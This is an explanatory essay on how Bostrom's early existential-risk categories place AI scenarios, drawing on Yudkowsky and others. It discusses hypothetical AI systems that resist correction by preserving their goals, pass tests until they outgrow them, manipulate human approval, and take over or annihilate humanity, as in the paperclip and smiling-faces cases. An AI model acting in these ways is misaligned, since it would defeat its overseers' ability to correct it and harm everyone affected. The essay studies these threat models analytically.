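# How superintelligence, uploads and machine evolution were placed in early existential risk taxonomies

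## The 2002 categories and how to sort a scenario with them

An existential risk is a risk whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which he first wrote up from a talk in 2001 and published the following year in the Journal of Evolution and Technology. The paper sorts twenty-three entries by outcome into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The total includes a catch-all for the unforeseen in each group. Artificial intelligence has entries in three of the four groups. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, dates the start of the field to this paper.

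Bostrom defines existential risks using a grid that classifies harms by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom says explicitly that this makes such events no less horrible. The same test should come first when sorting an AI scenario, since civilization could recover from many of the harms AI might cause.

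For Bostrom, whether a scenario counts as a risk also depends on its subjective probability, which is based on what people know when they face it. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time because nobody could then be sure.

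The definitions also depend on the term "posthumanity", which for Bostrom is a society of beings that humans might one day become, with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives than present humans. This is mainly what he means by humanity's "potential". Beard and Torres trace this idea to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and point out that most people do not share that view. A peaceful human society that stayed roughly as it is for as long as the Earth remained habitable would, by Bostrom's definitions, have suffered an existential disaster.

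### The four categories

A bang is a relatively sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate, that makes Earth-originating intelligent life extinct. Examples include a doomsday virus and an asteroid impact.

In a crunch, human life continues in some form but never develops into posthumanity. Civilization might collapse after using up the coal, oil and ores needed to rebuild, or becoming posthuman might be too technically difficult.

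In a shriek, some form of posthumanity comes about, but it is a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom's clearest example is a stable, intolerant world government that runs a posthuman world and permits only a small part of the good that such a world could contain.

In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value. The ordinary running down of the universe does not count, because a civilization that lasted until then would have realized a good part of its potential.

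Two of the names come from T. S. Eliot's poem *The Hollow Men*, in which the world ends with a whimper and not a bang. All four are in the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

### Questions that sort a scenario

Bostrom defines the categories and lists scenarios under each, but he gives no procedure for placing a new scenario. The order of questions below is reconstructed from his definitions and reproduces nearly all of his placements.

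1. Is the loss global and permanent? If not, the scenario is not an existential risk at all.
2. Does Earth-originating intelligent life end, and does it end suddenly? If both, it is a bang.
3. If humans survive, does posthumanity ever come about? If it never does, it is a crunch.
4. If posthumanity does come about, is it narrow from the start, or does it begin well and decay? Narrow from the start is a shriek, and later decay is a whimper.

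The same kind of world government, perhaps even with the same motives, can be a crunch or a shriek depending on the stage at which it freezes development, and Bostrom lists both. He imagines a fundamentalist movement that comes to dominate the world and uses surveillance or mind control to make its rule proof against revolt. If this happens before anyone becomes posthuman and stops them from ever doing so, the third question makes it a crunch. If a similar regime takes over a world that is already posthuman, or brings one about on its own narrow terms, the fourth question makes it a shriek. Nuclear war can also fall into two categories, as a bang if it kills everybody or a crunch if it leaves survivors who never rebuild.

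Bostrom himself raises one AI case that tests the third question. In a note to the crunches, he considers a badly programmed superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human intellectual ability, that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. He counts this as a crunch only if the machine is too limited to be some form of posthumanity itself; otherwise it is a shriek. (He writes "whimper" where the context calls for "crunch", apparently a slip.) So a machine can count as posthumanity even if no human being ever becomes posthuman, which fits poorly with his definition of posthumanity as something that "we might one day be able to become". A reader who takes that definition strictly will call the case a crunch.

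The second question has a similar difficulty. A superintelligence that killed every human and carried on with its own projects would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so a literal reading of the definition of a bang would exclude this case. Bostrom still classifies it as a bang, so anyone who wants to sort scenarios as he did has to ask the question mainly about humanity.

None of the four definitions covers a scenario in which ordinary humans die out slowly, over several centuries, without ever becoming posthuman. The extinction is not sudden, human life does not continue, and there is no posthuman civilization to be narrow or to decay. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of human fertility among the hazards he left off the list of bangs because they were too unlikely, which suggests that he would have called this scenario a bang and read "relatively sudden" very loosely. But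 he classes conquest by hostile aliens as a whimper because a civilization spread over a great stretch of space would take a long time to destroy. It is hard to see what common standard of speed covers both decisions.

### Four criteria in one scheme

These problems all arise because the categories use several criteria. Bangs are defined by survival, crunches by development and shrieks by desirability, while speed separates bangs from whimpers and helps to separate whimpers from shrieks. A scheme with a single criterion, such as the number of people left alive, would have no gaps or overlaps. But it could not distinguish a flourishing future from a wretched one with the same population, and Bostrom plainly wanted to make that distinction.

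Desirability causes the most disagreement about how to sort a scenario. Bostrom concedes that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, so he uses cases that would count as shrieks under most reasonable views. In his example, if a large part of what makes a posthuman future desirable is that it includes the people alive today, then even a smooth and entirely successful transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would have died before it. He adds in a note that, on the same assumption, the 150,000 deaths that occur worldwide every day are already part of a disaster that may be existential. He leaves open whether the assumption is right.

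The other categories also depend on values. Bostrom says that the definition of a bang assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. Calling an outcome a whimper requires a view about which things are worth keeping. The crunch category assumes that posthumanity is worth having, so a reader who sees nothing wrong with remaining human will have no use for it and will want to redraw its boundary with the shriek. Two people could therefore agree about every fact in an AI scenario and still sort it differently. When they do, it helps to ask which of the four questions they answered differently before arguing about the AI.

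### Where AI appears, and what the ranks mean

The AI entries involve superintelligence and uploads. An upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's processes. A transcending upload improves its own intelligence until it far exceeds everyone else's. The table gives each entry's place in Bostrom's list for its category, and the totals include the catch-all entries.

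| Category | Entry | Place | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Badly programmed superintelligence | 4th of 11 | Its makers give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind |
| Shriek | Take-over by a transcending upload | 1st of 4 | One upload outgrows everyone and shapes the world to its own preferences |
| Shriek | Flawed superintelligence | 2nd of 4 | It takes over and carries out faulty goals |
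| Shriek | Repressive totalitarian global regime | 3rd of 4 | In one version, a small group chooses the goals of the first superintelligence |
| Whimper | Erosion of our potential or core values by evolution | 1st of 3 | Uploads and machines that spend nothing on what we value outcompete those that do |

The third shriek is only partly an AI entry, since a repressive regime could also arise without AI. The crunches have no AI entry beyond the case in the note. Bostrom also considers a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability, as in popular films, and thinks it extremely unlikely to exterminate us. The machines in the table are dangerous because they are far more capable than people or multiply far faster.

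Bostrom writes that he tried to rank the bangs roughly by probability, "more to provide a basis for further discussion than to make any firm assertions", and later says that the order in all four lists indicates approximate relative probability. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth among the bangs, so in 2002 he thought it somewhat less likely to cause extinction than the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, or the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. He thought it more likely to do so than an engineered virus, and presumably much more likely than an asteroid, which came tenth. He gave no numerical probability for any of these.

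The ranks also hold only within a category, so the first shriek is not necessarily likelier than the fourth bang. Across categories, Bostrom says only that crunches are much less probable overall than bangs, that the shrieks "appear to have substantial probability", and that the evolutionary whimper should weigh heavily in long-term strategy. He spread the danger from superintelligence over two entries and part of a third, and uploads over two more, so fourth place is not his verdict on AI as a whole. A single heading for AI might well have stood higher than any single line in the table does.

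Still, nanotechnology was more on Bostrom's mind than AI was. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation where he had given the original talk, posted his announcement of the first version as *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. In the announcement he singled out destructive uses of nanotechnology and did not mention AI, though this may only reflect his audience. But in the paper itself he also recommends getting superintelligence early. He reasoned that we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, while a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period in which the world had dangerous nanotechnology and no defence against it. He thought that getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Someone who expected AI to be the greater danger, and who thought that more time would help make it safe, would probably have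 recommended the opposite order.

Bostrom's subjective opinion is that it would be misguided to set the probability of existential disaster as a whole below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He describes estimating our chances by assigning a probability to each way of failing and subtracting the sum from one. But he says he also relied on indirect arguments, such as what the absence of visible alien civilizations might tell us about our own chances, and had no room to show how he combined them. The figure is best taken as a considered guess, and it cannot be divided up to give a share for AI.

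The 2002 text also sets no time limit. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) restated the estimate as one for this century, which is a stronger claim. He cited two others alongside it: the philosopher John Leslie's 30 per cent chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees's view that our odds of surviving this century are no better than even. Leslie's estimate covers only extinction, while Bostrom's also includes futures in which billions of people live on, so they measure different things. Bostrom suspected that the sample was biased, because people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. In his 2013 revision, *Existential Risk*, he described 10 to 20 per cent for the century as fairly typical among those who had looked into it.

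### Leslie's list and Joy's technologies

Bostrom cites two predecessors who had already put computers on a list of ways humanity could end. Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996. The engineer Ronald Bracewell's review of the book in Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), reprints its whole list. The list starts with well-recognised risks such as nuclear war and pollution, followed by natural disasters, man-made disasters and risks from philosophy, including the doctrine that only reducing suffering matters. "Disasters connected with computers" is fourth of the nine man-made disasters, between nanotechnology and the failure of some other technology that people had come to depend on for survival.

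Leslie (1996) explained what he had in mind in *The end is nigh*, an article published shortly before the book. Computers controlled nuclear weapons to a degree that governments kept secret, and they ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. People in artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century, and several suggested it might then be good if computers replaced all of us. Leslie thought this was bad philosophy because it was far from clear that a computer, however clever, would be conscious and so have a life worth living.

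In the article, Leslie first guessed a 5 per cent chance of extinction within five centuries, then raised it to 40 after considering the doomsday argument. In the book, he put it at 30. The doomsday argument holds that if humanity lasted millions of years and filled the galaxy, people alive now would be among a tiny early fraction of everyone who ever lived, and that this is a reason to expect a shorter future. Bostrom thought it a mistake to apply the argument to our actual situation. His estimate of 25 per cent is close to Leslie's 30 but rests on different grounds.

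The second predecessor, Bill Joy, was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) grouped the dangers under genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He saw self-replication as their common feature, since one robot can become many, while a bomb goes off only once. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by 2030, and thought that an intelligent robot might be possible by then. He considered it only a small step from such a robot to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself. His remedy was relinquishment, meaning that people would stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

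A list by technology is convenient for somebody who has to decide what to regulate, but each heading covers very different outcomes. Under robotics, Joy discusses the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction that robot industries in a free market would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until biological humans could not afford to live. He also quotes a passage in which a small elite controls the machines and either exterminates everybody else or keeps them as contented domestic animals. And he worries that people who downloaded themselves into machines would no longer be human in any sense that we understand. Only some of these outcomes involve anyone's death. Joy himself remarks that estimates such as Leslie's leave out "many horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction".

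Bostrom's scheme made room for those outcomes, since three of its four categories do not require human extinction. Beard and Torres regard this, more than any particular scenario, as what is new in the paper. Earlier writers had mostly dealt with single threats and with extinction or collapse, whereas Bostrom asked about every way of losing the future that humanity might have had. The scenario in which people are reduced to domestic animals now counts as a crunch if nobody ever gets beyond that condition, or a shriek if the elite become posthuman and keep the benefits to themselves. Leslie's replacement of humans by computers also becomes more complicated. It is simply a disaster if the only question is whether humans go extinct, but once the question is about the potential of intelligent life, it matters a great deal what the replacements are like. Leslie's doubt about machine consciousness,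 which had been a side remark, then becomes central.

The change also affects how remedies are judged. If people pushed Joy's relinquishment far enough and never relaxed it, humanity would never become posthuman, and Bostrom would have to class the result as a crunch. He similarly says that without technology our chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil, because never developing it is one of the disasters. Joy would hardly have accepted this, since he doubted that near-immortality through robotics was a utopia worth pursuing. Because they disagree about what kind of future humanity should want, no estimate of the dangers of robots will settle the dispute.

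Bostrom's categories sort risks by outcome, but the entries within each category are still mostly causes, such as nanotechnology, nuclear war and superintelligence. Beard and Torres find what they call the etiological approach in both Leslie and Bostrom. This approach separates risks by their primary causes and looks for places to break the chain that leads to catastrophe. Listing causes is useful because the outcome becomes clear only at the end. An engineer who discovers that a powerful system has the wrong goals has learned something about a cause, but cannot tell from that alone whether the result would be a bang or a shriek.

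## Placing a superintelligence with faulty goals

Bostrom lists a superintelligence with faulty goals twice in the 2002 paper, as a bang in entry 4.4 and as a shriek in entry 6.2. The second entry is a single sentence that begins with "Again", so he knew he was repeating the cause. Everyone dies in entry 4.4. Bostrom doesn't say in entry 6.2 what happens to people, but its place among the shrieks implies that some form of posthumanity exists afterwards, in a world that realizes very little of what was possible. He doesn't say which outcome is more likely if the goals are faulty.

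### The subgoal error

Entry 4.4 assumes that the makers of the first superintelligence might give it goals that lead it to kill everyone, and that its intellectual advantage would give it the power to do so. In Bostrom's example of such a mistake, people accidentally turn a subgoal, which a system pursues only as a means to another goal, into a supergoal, which it pursues for its own sake. They tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question.

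He leaves out the steps in between, but the work he cites for further analysis supplies them:

1. For the person who asks, solving the problem is a subgoal. They want the solution because somebody will read it or use it, and they want many other things far more.
2. The programmers make the solution the machine's supergoal, and those other purposes drop out.
3. More computing power makes a solution likelier or quicker, so the machine forms a subgoal of its own, which is to get as much computing power as it can.
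4. Nothing in the machine's goals gives any weight to how matter is arranged now, including the matter in human bodies. It therefore converts everything within reach, even if the last planet adds almost nothing to its chance of success.

The machine follows its instructions throughout, and it has no need to hate anyone or to want its freedom.

Bostrom cites version 0.9 of a work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The finished text, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), is a near-book-length study of how to design an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. The mathematical problem there is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had then proved, and Yudkowsky calls the scenario the Riemann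 Hypothesis Catastrophe. He presents it as a version of one of the failures people most often asked about, so the idea was already in circulation. It may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, according to LessWrong's short reference entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*.

Yudkowsky describes two ways the catastrophe could happen. One is a failure of foresight, in which the AI has good supergoals but does not look far enough ahead to notice that converting the solar system would violate them. He does not find this very worrying. He argues that a simple check on how many grams of matter an action would affect could prompt the AI to think harder before acting. An AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system would also be clever enough to see that doing so was unfriendly, and researchers would first see many harmless mistakes of the same type in the laboratory.

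The other way is to make the solution the AI's supergoal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" and total recklessness on the part of the makers. But he also noticed subtler forms of the proposal among people who worried about controlling AI. They wanted to fix some rule or task in the machine as an absolute, because they saw any sensitivity to context as a loophole. He thought this made things worse, since a machine that has a rule without the reasons for it can't tell when following it defeats the rule's purpose.

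Bostrom's description of people promoting a subgoal by mistake matches the case of the wrong supergoal. His example for the fourth most probable bang was therefore an error that his own source, Yudkowsky, thought any sensible designer could easily avoid. The two don't quite contradict each other, because Yudkowsky was writing about what a competent project would do, and Bostrom about what might happen, including in incompetent projects. But anyone who followed the reference in 2002 would have found a good deal of reassurance along with the analysis.

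### Paperclips and smiling faces

The better-known version of the example came a year later in Bostrom's (2003) *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which uses paperclips for two purposes. Bostrom first mentions a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Later he describes such a machine as the result of an accident, in which a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), an online reference entry, suggests that paperclips work well as an example because nobody is likely to give a machine this goal, and because it carries none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning wars.

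Unlike the calculator, which can finish its proof, the paperclip machine can never finish its task because it can always make another paperclip, and this affects how to classify it. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that had achieved something no later event could undo would probably become inactive, lock on to some leftover subgoal, or act at random. The paperclip machine never reaches that point, so it has a reason to keep itself running for as long as it can.

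Directly after the paperclip example, Bostrom describes a subtler failure, which is the closest he comes to filling in entry 6.2. A superintelligence builds a world that looks good by present standards, but it is a "false utopia" because people have lost, for good, something they need in order to flourish. He also explains why the machine could not be expected to correct itself. If its top goal is X, changing that goal to Y would make X less likely, so the machine would judge the change a mistake. Bostrom finds this reassuring because a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. But a faulty one would keep its goals for the same reason, which would make the harm permanent, as an existential disaster requires. The argument assumes that the machine has a definite top goal. Bostrom says that humans often lack one, but he recommends building a superintelligence that has one.

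Nearly a decade later, Bostrom (2012) generalized the point in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as acquiring resources. Together they explain why the particular goal in the example hardly matters. Neither thesis covers how likely a careful team is to install a bad goal.

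Yudkowsky returned to that question in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He divides failures to build a friendly AI into philosophical and technical ones. In a philosophical failure, the makers try to build the wrong thing, so they would help nobody even if they succeeded. In a technical failure, the code runs as written, but the makers misunderstood what they had written.

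Yudkowsky illustrates technical failure with a story about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photographs with tanks and 100 of empty forest, and used half of each set for training. The network classified the other 100 photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warns that the story may be apocryphal, but says that failures of this type are a real concern for people who build such networks.

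He then applies it to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard for a superintelligence that learns to value human happiness. Suppose that programmers train a network to recognise smiling faces and use it to supply the AI's goals. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so everything appears to work. Once it is far more capable, it may fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, because the network classifies those as smiles too. By then the programmers can no longer correct it. Even if the AI understood what they had really wanted, its code would give it no reason to act on that.

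In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), a response to a draft of the chapter, Hibbard objects that Yudkowsky confuses reinforcement learning, a general framework for separating a system's motives from its means, with one particular algorithm. Hibbard's later design had two layers. People's expressions of agreement would train the system to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would then reinforce its actions. His objection is fair when applied to the tank story, which has no reinforcement learning in it. A design that keeps consulting people is also less exposed than one that learns from a fixed set of pictures. But it still relies on people's expressions of agreement remaining a good guide once the system can manipulate them, and a different learning algorithm does not remove that difficulty.

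The chapter's smiling faces example changes the case for entry 4.4 more than the paperclip example does. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that only reckless makers would give an AI the wrong supergoal. The smiling faces example shows how careful makers could do so without noticing, because the AI would pass their tests until it became more capable than the tests allowed for. If that is right, the bang deserves more weight than the mathematical problem example alone justifies.

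However, whether a failure is technical or philosophical does not determine the scenario's category. A galaxy full of molecular smiles would be a bang because it leaves no room for people. Yudkowsky also imagines programmers who define "do what I mean" as maximizing their own satisfaction with the code, and a superintelligence that rewrites their brains until they are perfectly satisfied. This too is a technical failure, but the programmers survive. If the machine did the same to everyone and kept them that way, the result would be a shriek.

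### Whether the machine counts as a survivor

The paperclip machine outlives everyone, so classifying this outcome as a bang again raises the problem that an intelligence from Earth survives. At least three responses are possible, with different consequences.

The first is to say that a machine is not life. This keeps every case of human extinction by AI among the bangs, and it probably fits how most people use the word "life". But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Bostrom treats uploads as possible members of a posthuman civilization, and he allows in his note to the crunches that a superintelligence could be posthumanity too. It would be odd for something to count as posthumanity without being alive in the relevant sense.

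A second approach is to count the machine only if it is conscious or its existence is valuable in some other way. Bostrom worries elsewhere in the paper that the successful beings of the far future might not be conscious, so he clearly thought consciousness mattered. Under this approach, two events that look the same from outside can belong in different categories. If the machine that kills everyone has no inner life, the event is a bang. If the machine is conscious but spends eternity on paperclips, the event is more like a shriek. And if conscious machines went on to build a rich civilization of their own, it might not be an existential disaster, even though they had murdered every living person. A commenter on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that a future with vast numbers of AIs that do not share human goals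 could be wonderful if they are conscious and would be dead if they are not. Many people will find this view hard to accept, and it makes the classification depend on a question about machine consciousness that nobody knows how to answer.

The third possibility is that Bostrom worded the definition loosely and was thinking of human extinction. There is good evidence for this in the text, since he writes of annihilating "humankind" in entry 4.4 and in his discussion of nuclear war, and describes an existential risk as one in which "humankind as a whole is imperiled". For asteroids and viruses, "humankind" and the definition's wording cover the same events, so he had little occasion to choose between them. He knew the two could differ, since he remarks in passing that films rarely show humanity going extinct suddenly "without being replaced by some other civilization". But he does not apply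 the distinction to his list.

Loose wording best explains the placement of entry 4.4, and that explanation supports sorting by human extinction. However, this test conflicts with Bostrom's note about posthumanity, which implies that a sufficiently capable machine is a narrow kind of survivor. Applied consistently, the note would move the paperclip machine from the bangs to the shrieks and leave very little in entry 4.4. Bostrom never reconciles the note with the entry. Whether the machine's own existence has value is still worth asking, but it is clearer to record the answer separately than to let it decide the category.

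### Four cases

The solar-system calculator is a bang because everyone dies quickly. It is also a bang on some readings that would exclude the paperclip machine. If the calculator stops after finding its proof, as Yudkowsky thought it might, Earth-originating intelligence has ended even for someone who counts the machine as alive. On that view, though, the extinction happens when the machine stops, which could be long after the last human death, and whether it is still "relatively sudden" depends on how hard the problem was.

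If a superintelligence with faulty goals keeps people alive, the outcome is usually a shriek. In the false utopia, people may have long lives and great abilities but lack most of what would make these worth having. A shriek realizes only an "extremely narrow band" of what is possible and desirable, so a superintelligence that got human values slightly wrong but secured most of a good future would not have caused an existential disaster. Bostrom gives no threshold for how bad the fault has to be. A shriek also requires some form of posthumanity. If the machine keeps people as they are now, comfortable and unable to change, the outcome is a shriek only if the machine itself counts as posthumanity. Otherwise it is a crunch.

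The same difficulty arises with a machine that blocks all progress. Bostrom's footnote 11 calls this case a "whimper" where "crunch" would fit. The journal version also has "whimper", so the word is not a copying error in the later web page. The inference that he meant "crunch" is strong, because the footnote is attached to the last entry in his list of crunches. A whimper also requires a posthuman civilization that arises and then decays, and in this case none has arisen.

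With that correction, very few superintelligences could count as a crunch. The machine must be able to permanently stop every laboratory and government on Earth from making progress, yet be too limited to count as posthuman. Under the definition Bostrom adopted in 2003, a superintelligence vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills, so it is hard to call its intellect limited. It would have to be limited in some other way, perhaps because it lacks consciousness, or because it is a single mind and posthumanity is supposed to be a society. A more natural candidate is a system that excels at surveillance and enforcing a ban on research but can do little else. There is little doubt that this would be a crunch, but it would resemble a better-equipped version of the permanent world government in entry 5.2, and it is debatable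 whether it would be a superintelligence.

The fourth case is a war with robots of roughly human ability. In footnote 12, Bostrom puts the chance that they would exterminate us very low. He attributes the idea to the mass media and to the roboticist Kevin Warwick's book *March of the Machines*. The footnote is attached to the list of shrieks, but if the robots did exterminate everyone, the outcome would be a bang by the test of human extinction. Robots only about as capable as we are would hardly qualify as posthumanity. A war from which people recovered would not be an existential disaster.

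Bostrom does not explain his low estimate in the footnote, but the paper contains two reasons for it. The machine in entry 4.4 wins because of its enormous intellectual advantage, which these robots lack. He also thinks that people overrate scenarios that make good stories. A film in which heroes fight off robot warriors is more fun to watch than one in which everybody suddenly dies, so the war may seem more realistic than it is. The second reason is a useful caution about intuitions, but it doesn't show how such a war would go. The first is stronger, though Bostrom weakened it a year later by pointing out that artificial minds would cost almost nothing to copy. A million robots with human ability, appearing in a short time and sharing one set of goals, would be a different opponent from a million people. But they would still need bodies and factories, and the humans would start with the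 armies. If the robots then made themselves much more intelligent, this would become one of Bostrom's other scenarios.

### The case for getting superintelligence early

Despite these entries, Bostrom advised developing superintelligence early, as part of what he calls differential technological development. He thought a complete ban on a profitable technology was usually impossible to enforce, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, such as vaccines or defences against self-replicating nanotechnology. He put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up because it could reduce many risks at once.

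In 2003 Bostrom set out the reasoning more fully. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with nanotechnology, so humanity faces only one of the dangers unaided. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimize the overall risk.

Let *n* be the probability that nanotechnology causes an existential disaster if it comes first, and *s* the probability that superintelligence does. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*). If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 1 − *s*, assuming that a good superintelligence completely removes the danger from nanotechnology. The second figure is higher whenever *n* is above zero, so on this assumption the argument for developing superintelligence first looks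 decisive.

But this assumes that *s* is the same in both orders. If extra time makes superintelligence safer, the risk is higher when it comes early. Bostrom gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. If nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk and a late superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk, the chance of surviving both is 72 per cent, and hurrying is worthwhile only if the risk from an early superintelligence is below 28 per cent. The value of *s* also has to include the shrieks. Counting only the bang in fourth place makes *s* too low and overstates the case for haste.

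We could face the dangers of superintelligence better or worse prepared, even if Bostrom is right that we will have to face them "at some point no matter what". His own principle suggests speeding up research on how to give a superintelligence good goals, so that the research is done before superintelligence arrives, just as he wanted defences against nanotechnology before the weapons. He did not draw that conclusion in 2002. He came closer in 2003 with the words "with great care", but care takes time, and he does not say how much delay it would justify.

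Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic contains arguments both for and against delaying general AI. He insists that people must solve the problem of friendliness before they build general AI, and he expects the foundations to take years to lay. But he also argues that better computers reduce how much anyone needs to understand to build an AI, and that there is no obvious reason why they should make it easier to build a friendly one. Delay alone could therefore raise the risk by letting less competent people succeed, so waiting is useful only if people spend the time working on friendliness.

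Nobody has built the general-purpose molecular assembler that Bostrom feared in 2002, so the danger superintelligence was supposed to save us from is taking longer to arrive than he allowed for. That lowers *n* for any period in which people might build superintelligence first, and it weakens this reason to hurry. Someone could make the same argument about engineered viruses instead of nanotechnology, but they would have to show that a superintelligence would reduce that risk by more than the steps toward building it increase it.

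Bostrom preferred that superintelligence arrive before nanotechnology, with one main exception. If it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds rather than through artificial intelligence, nanotechnology might have to come first, because it would make uploading much easier. An upload would at least start out with human values, without a programmer having to specify them, though whether that would make it safer depends on whose values they were.

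## Placing an uploaded mind that takes over

An upload would start out with human values, but the transcending upload that takes over the world in entry 6.1 has the values of one selfish person. Bostrom listed this scenario first among the shrieks, so in 2002 he thought it more likely than a shriek caused by a superintelligence with faulty goals.

### How uploading would work

Bostrom says what uploading would achieve and leaves the method to the works he cites. In one of these, the economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines taking a brain apart, identifying each small unit and its connections, and running a model of the whole on a computer. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how researchers now attempt this with animal brains:

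1. **Scan.** They chemically fix the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices finely enough to see each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. This destroys the brain.
2. **Reconstruct.** Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram.
3. **Emulate.** A computer runs a model of each neuron, connected as in the diagram, and exchanges signals with a real or virtual body.

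The diagram alone is not enough for the last stage. It leaves out how strong each signal is and how connections change as the animal learns, so researchers have to measure these separately or guess.

Hanson compares uploading to moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can do this without understanding the program if they understand the language it was written in. Similarly, someone who understood neurons well enough might copy a mind without knowing how it thinks.

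Zanichelli and colleagues separate emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The upload in entry 6.1 has to be an emulation, because Bostrom says that a successful upload keeps the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness.

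### The conditions in entry 6.1

Bostrom describes the scenario as a short series of suppositions. The right-hand column of the table is inferred from his categories, since he does not discuss what happens if one of the suppositions is false.

| Condition | Likely result if it fails |
|---|---|
| Uploads come before human-level AI | The upload enters a world with AI at least as capable as itself, and the entries on superintelligence matter more |
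| Enhancement feeds on itself | Uploads may be fast and numerous, but none becomes superintelligent |
| The process is sudden | Others have time to upload, catch up or impose rules; the result may be good, or competition may end in a whimper |
| One upload leads while everyone else stays near human level | Several powerful uploads bargain or fight; a shriek if the winners shut out everyone else |
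| The leader is egoistical | A generous leader could share the benefits widely, and there need be no existential disaster |
| It stops others from uploading | Others become posthuman too; a shriek only if the leader confines them in some other way |

Six conditions are a lot for the most likely entry in a category. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all six holding would be about 12 per cent. That figure is only an illustration, and the conditions about motive are less strict than they seem. An idealistic upload that wanted everyone to live by its religion could produce just as narrow a world as a selfish one, though Bostrom puts that motive under repressive regimes.

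A selfish leader that cared mainly about staying in control would also have a practical reason to stop others from uploading, because anyone who uploaded later could go through the same process of enhancement and become a rival. The leader might not otherwise care how others lived, and in a very large posthuman world it could give them a good life while giving up little.

How likely the leader is to be selfish depends on who is uploaded first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an uploaded human as very powerful and disconnected from humanity, but also as mostly aligned in a sense. But an upload might be aligned with only one person, as in Bostrom's scenario. Most people have never had to show how they would behave with unlimited power, and many absolute rulers have behaved badly. The first person uploaded might not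 have been chosen for their character, either. Hanson suggests that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of later revival, if it were easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains.

### Why the result is a shriek

A takeover by an uploaded mind is a shriek because at least one mind that used to be human has become posthuman, but the world contains so little of what posthumanity could have offered. It is not a bang, because human values, and presumably consciousness, have survived in the upload. Nor is it a crunch, even if the upload keeps everyone else at a human level forever, because the upload itself counts as posthuman. Calling one mind a posthuman "society" is still somewhat strained, although an upload that copied itself could make a society of a sort.

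If the upload killed everybody else, sorting by human extinction would no longer give a clear answer, because the upload might itself count as a human survivor. It has a much better claim to be one than a paperclip machine does. Anyone who accepts that claim will still call the outcome a shriek, but it is a bang if being human requires a human body.

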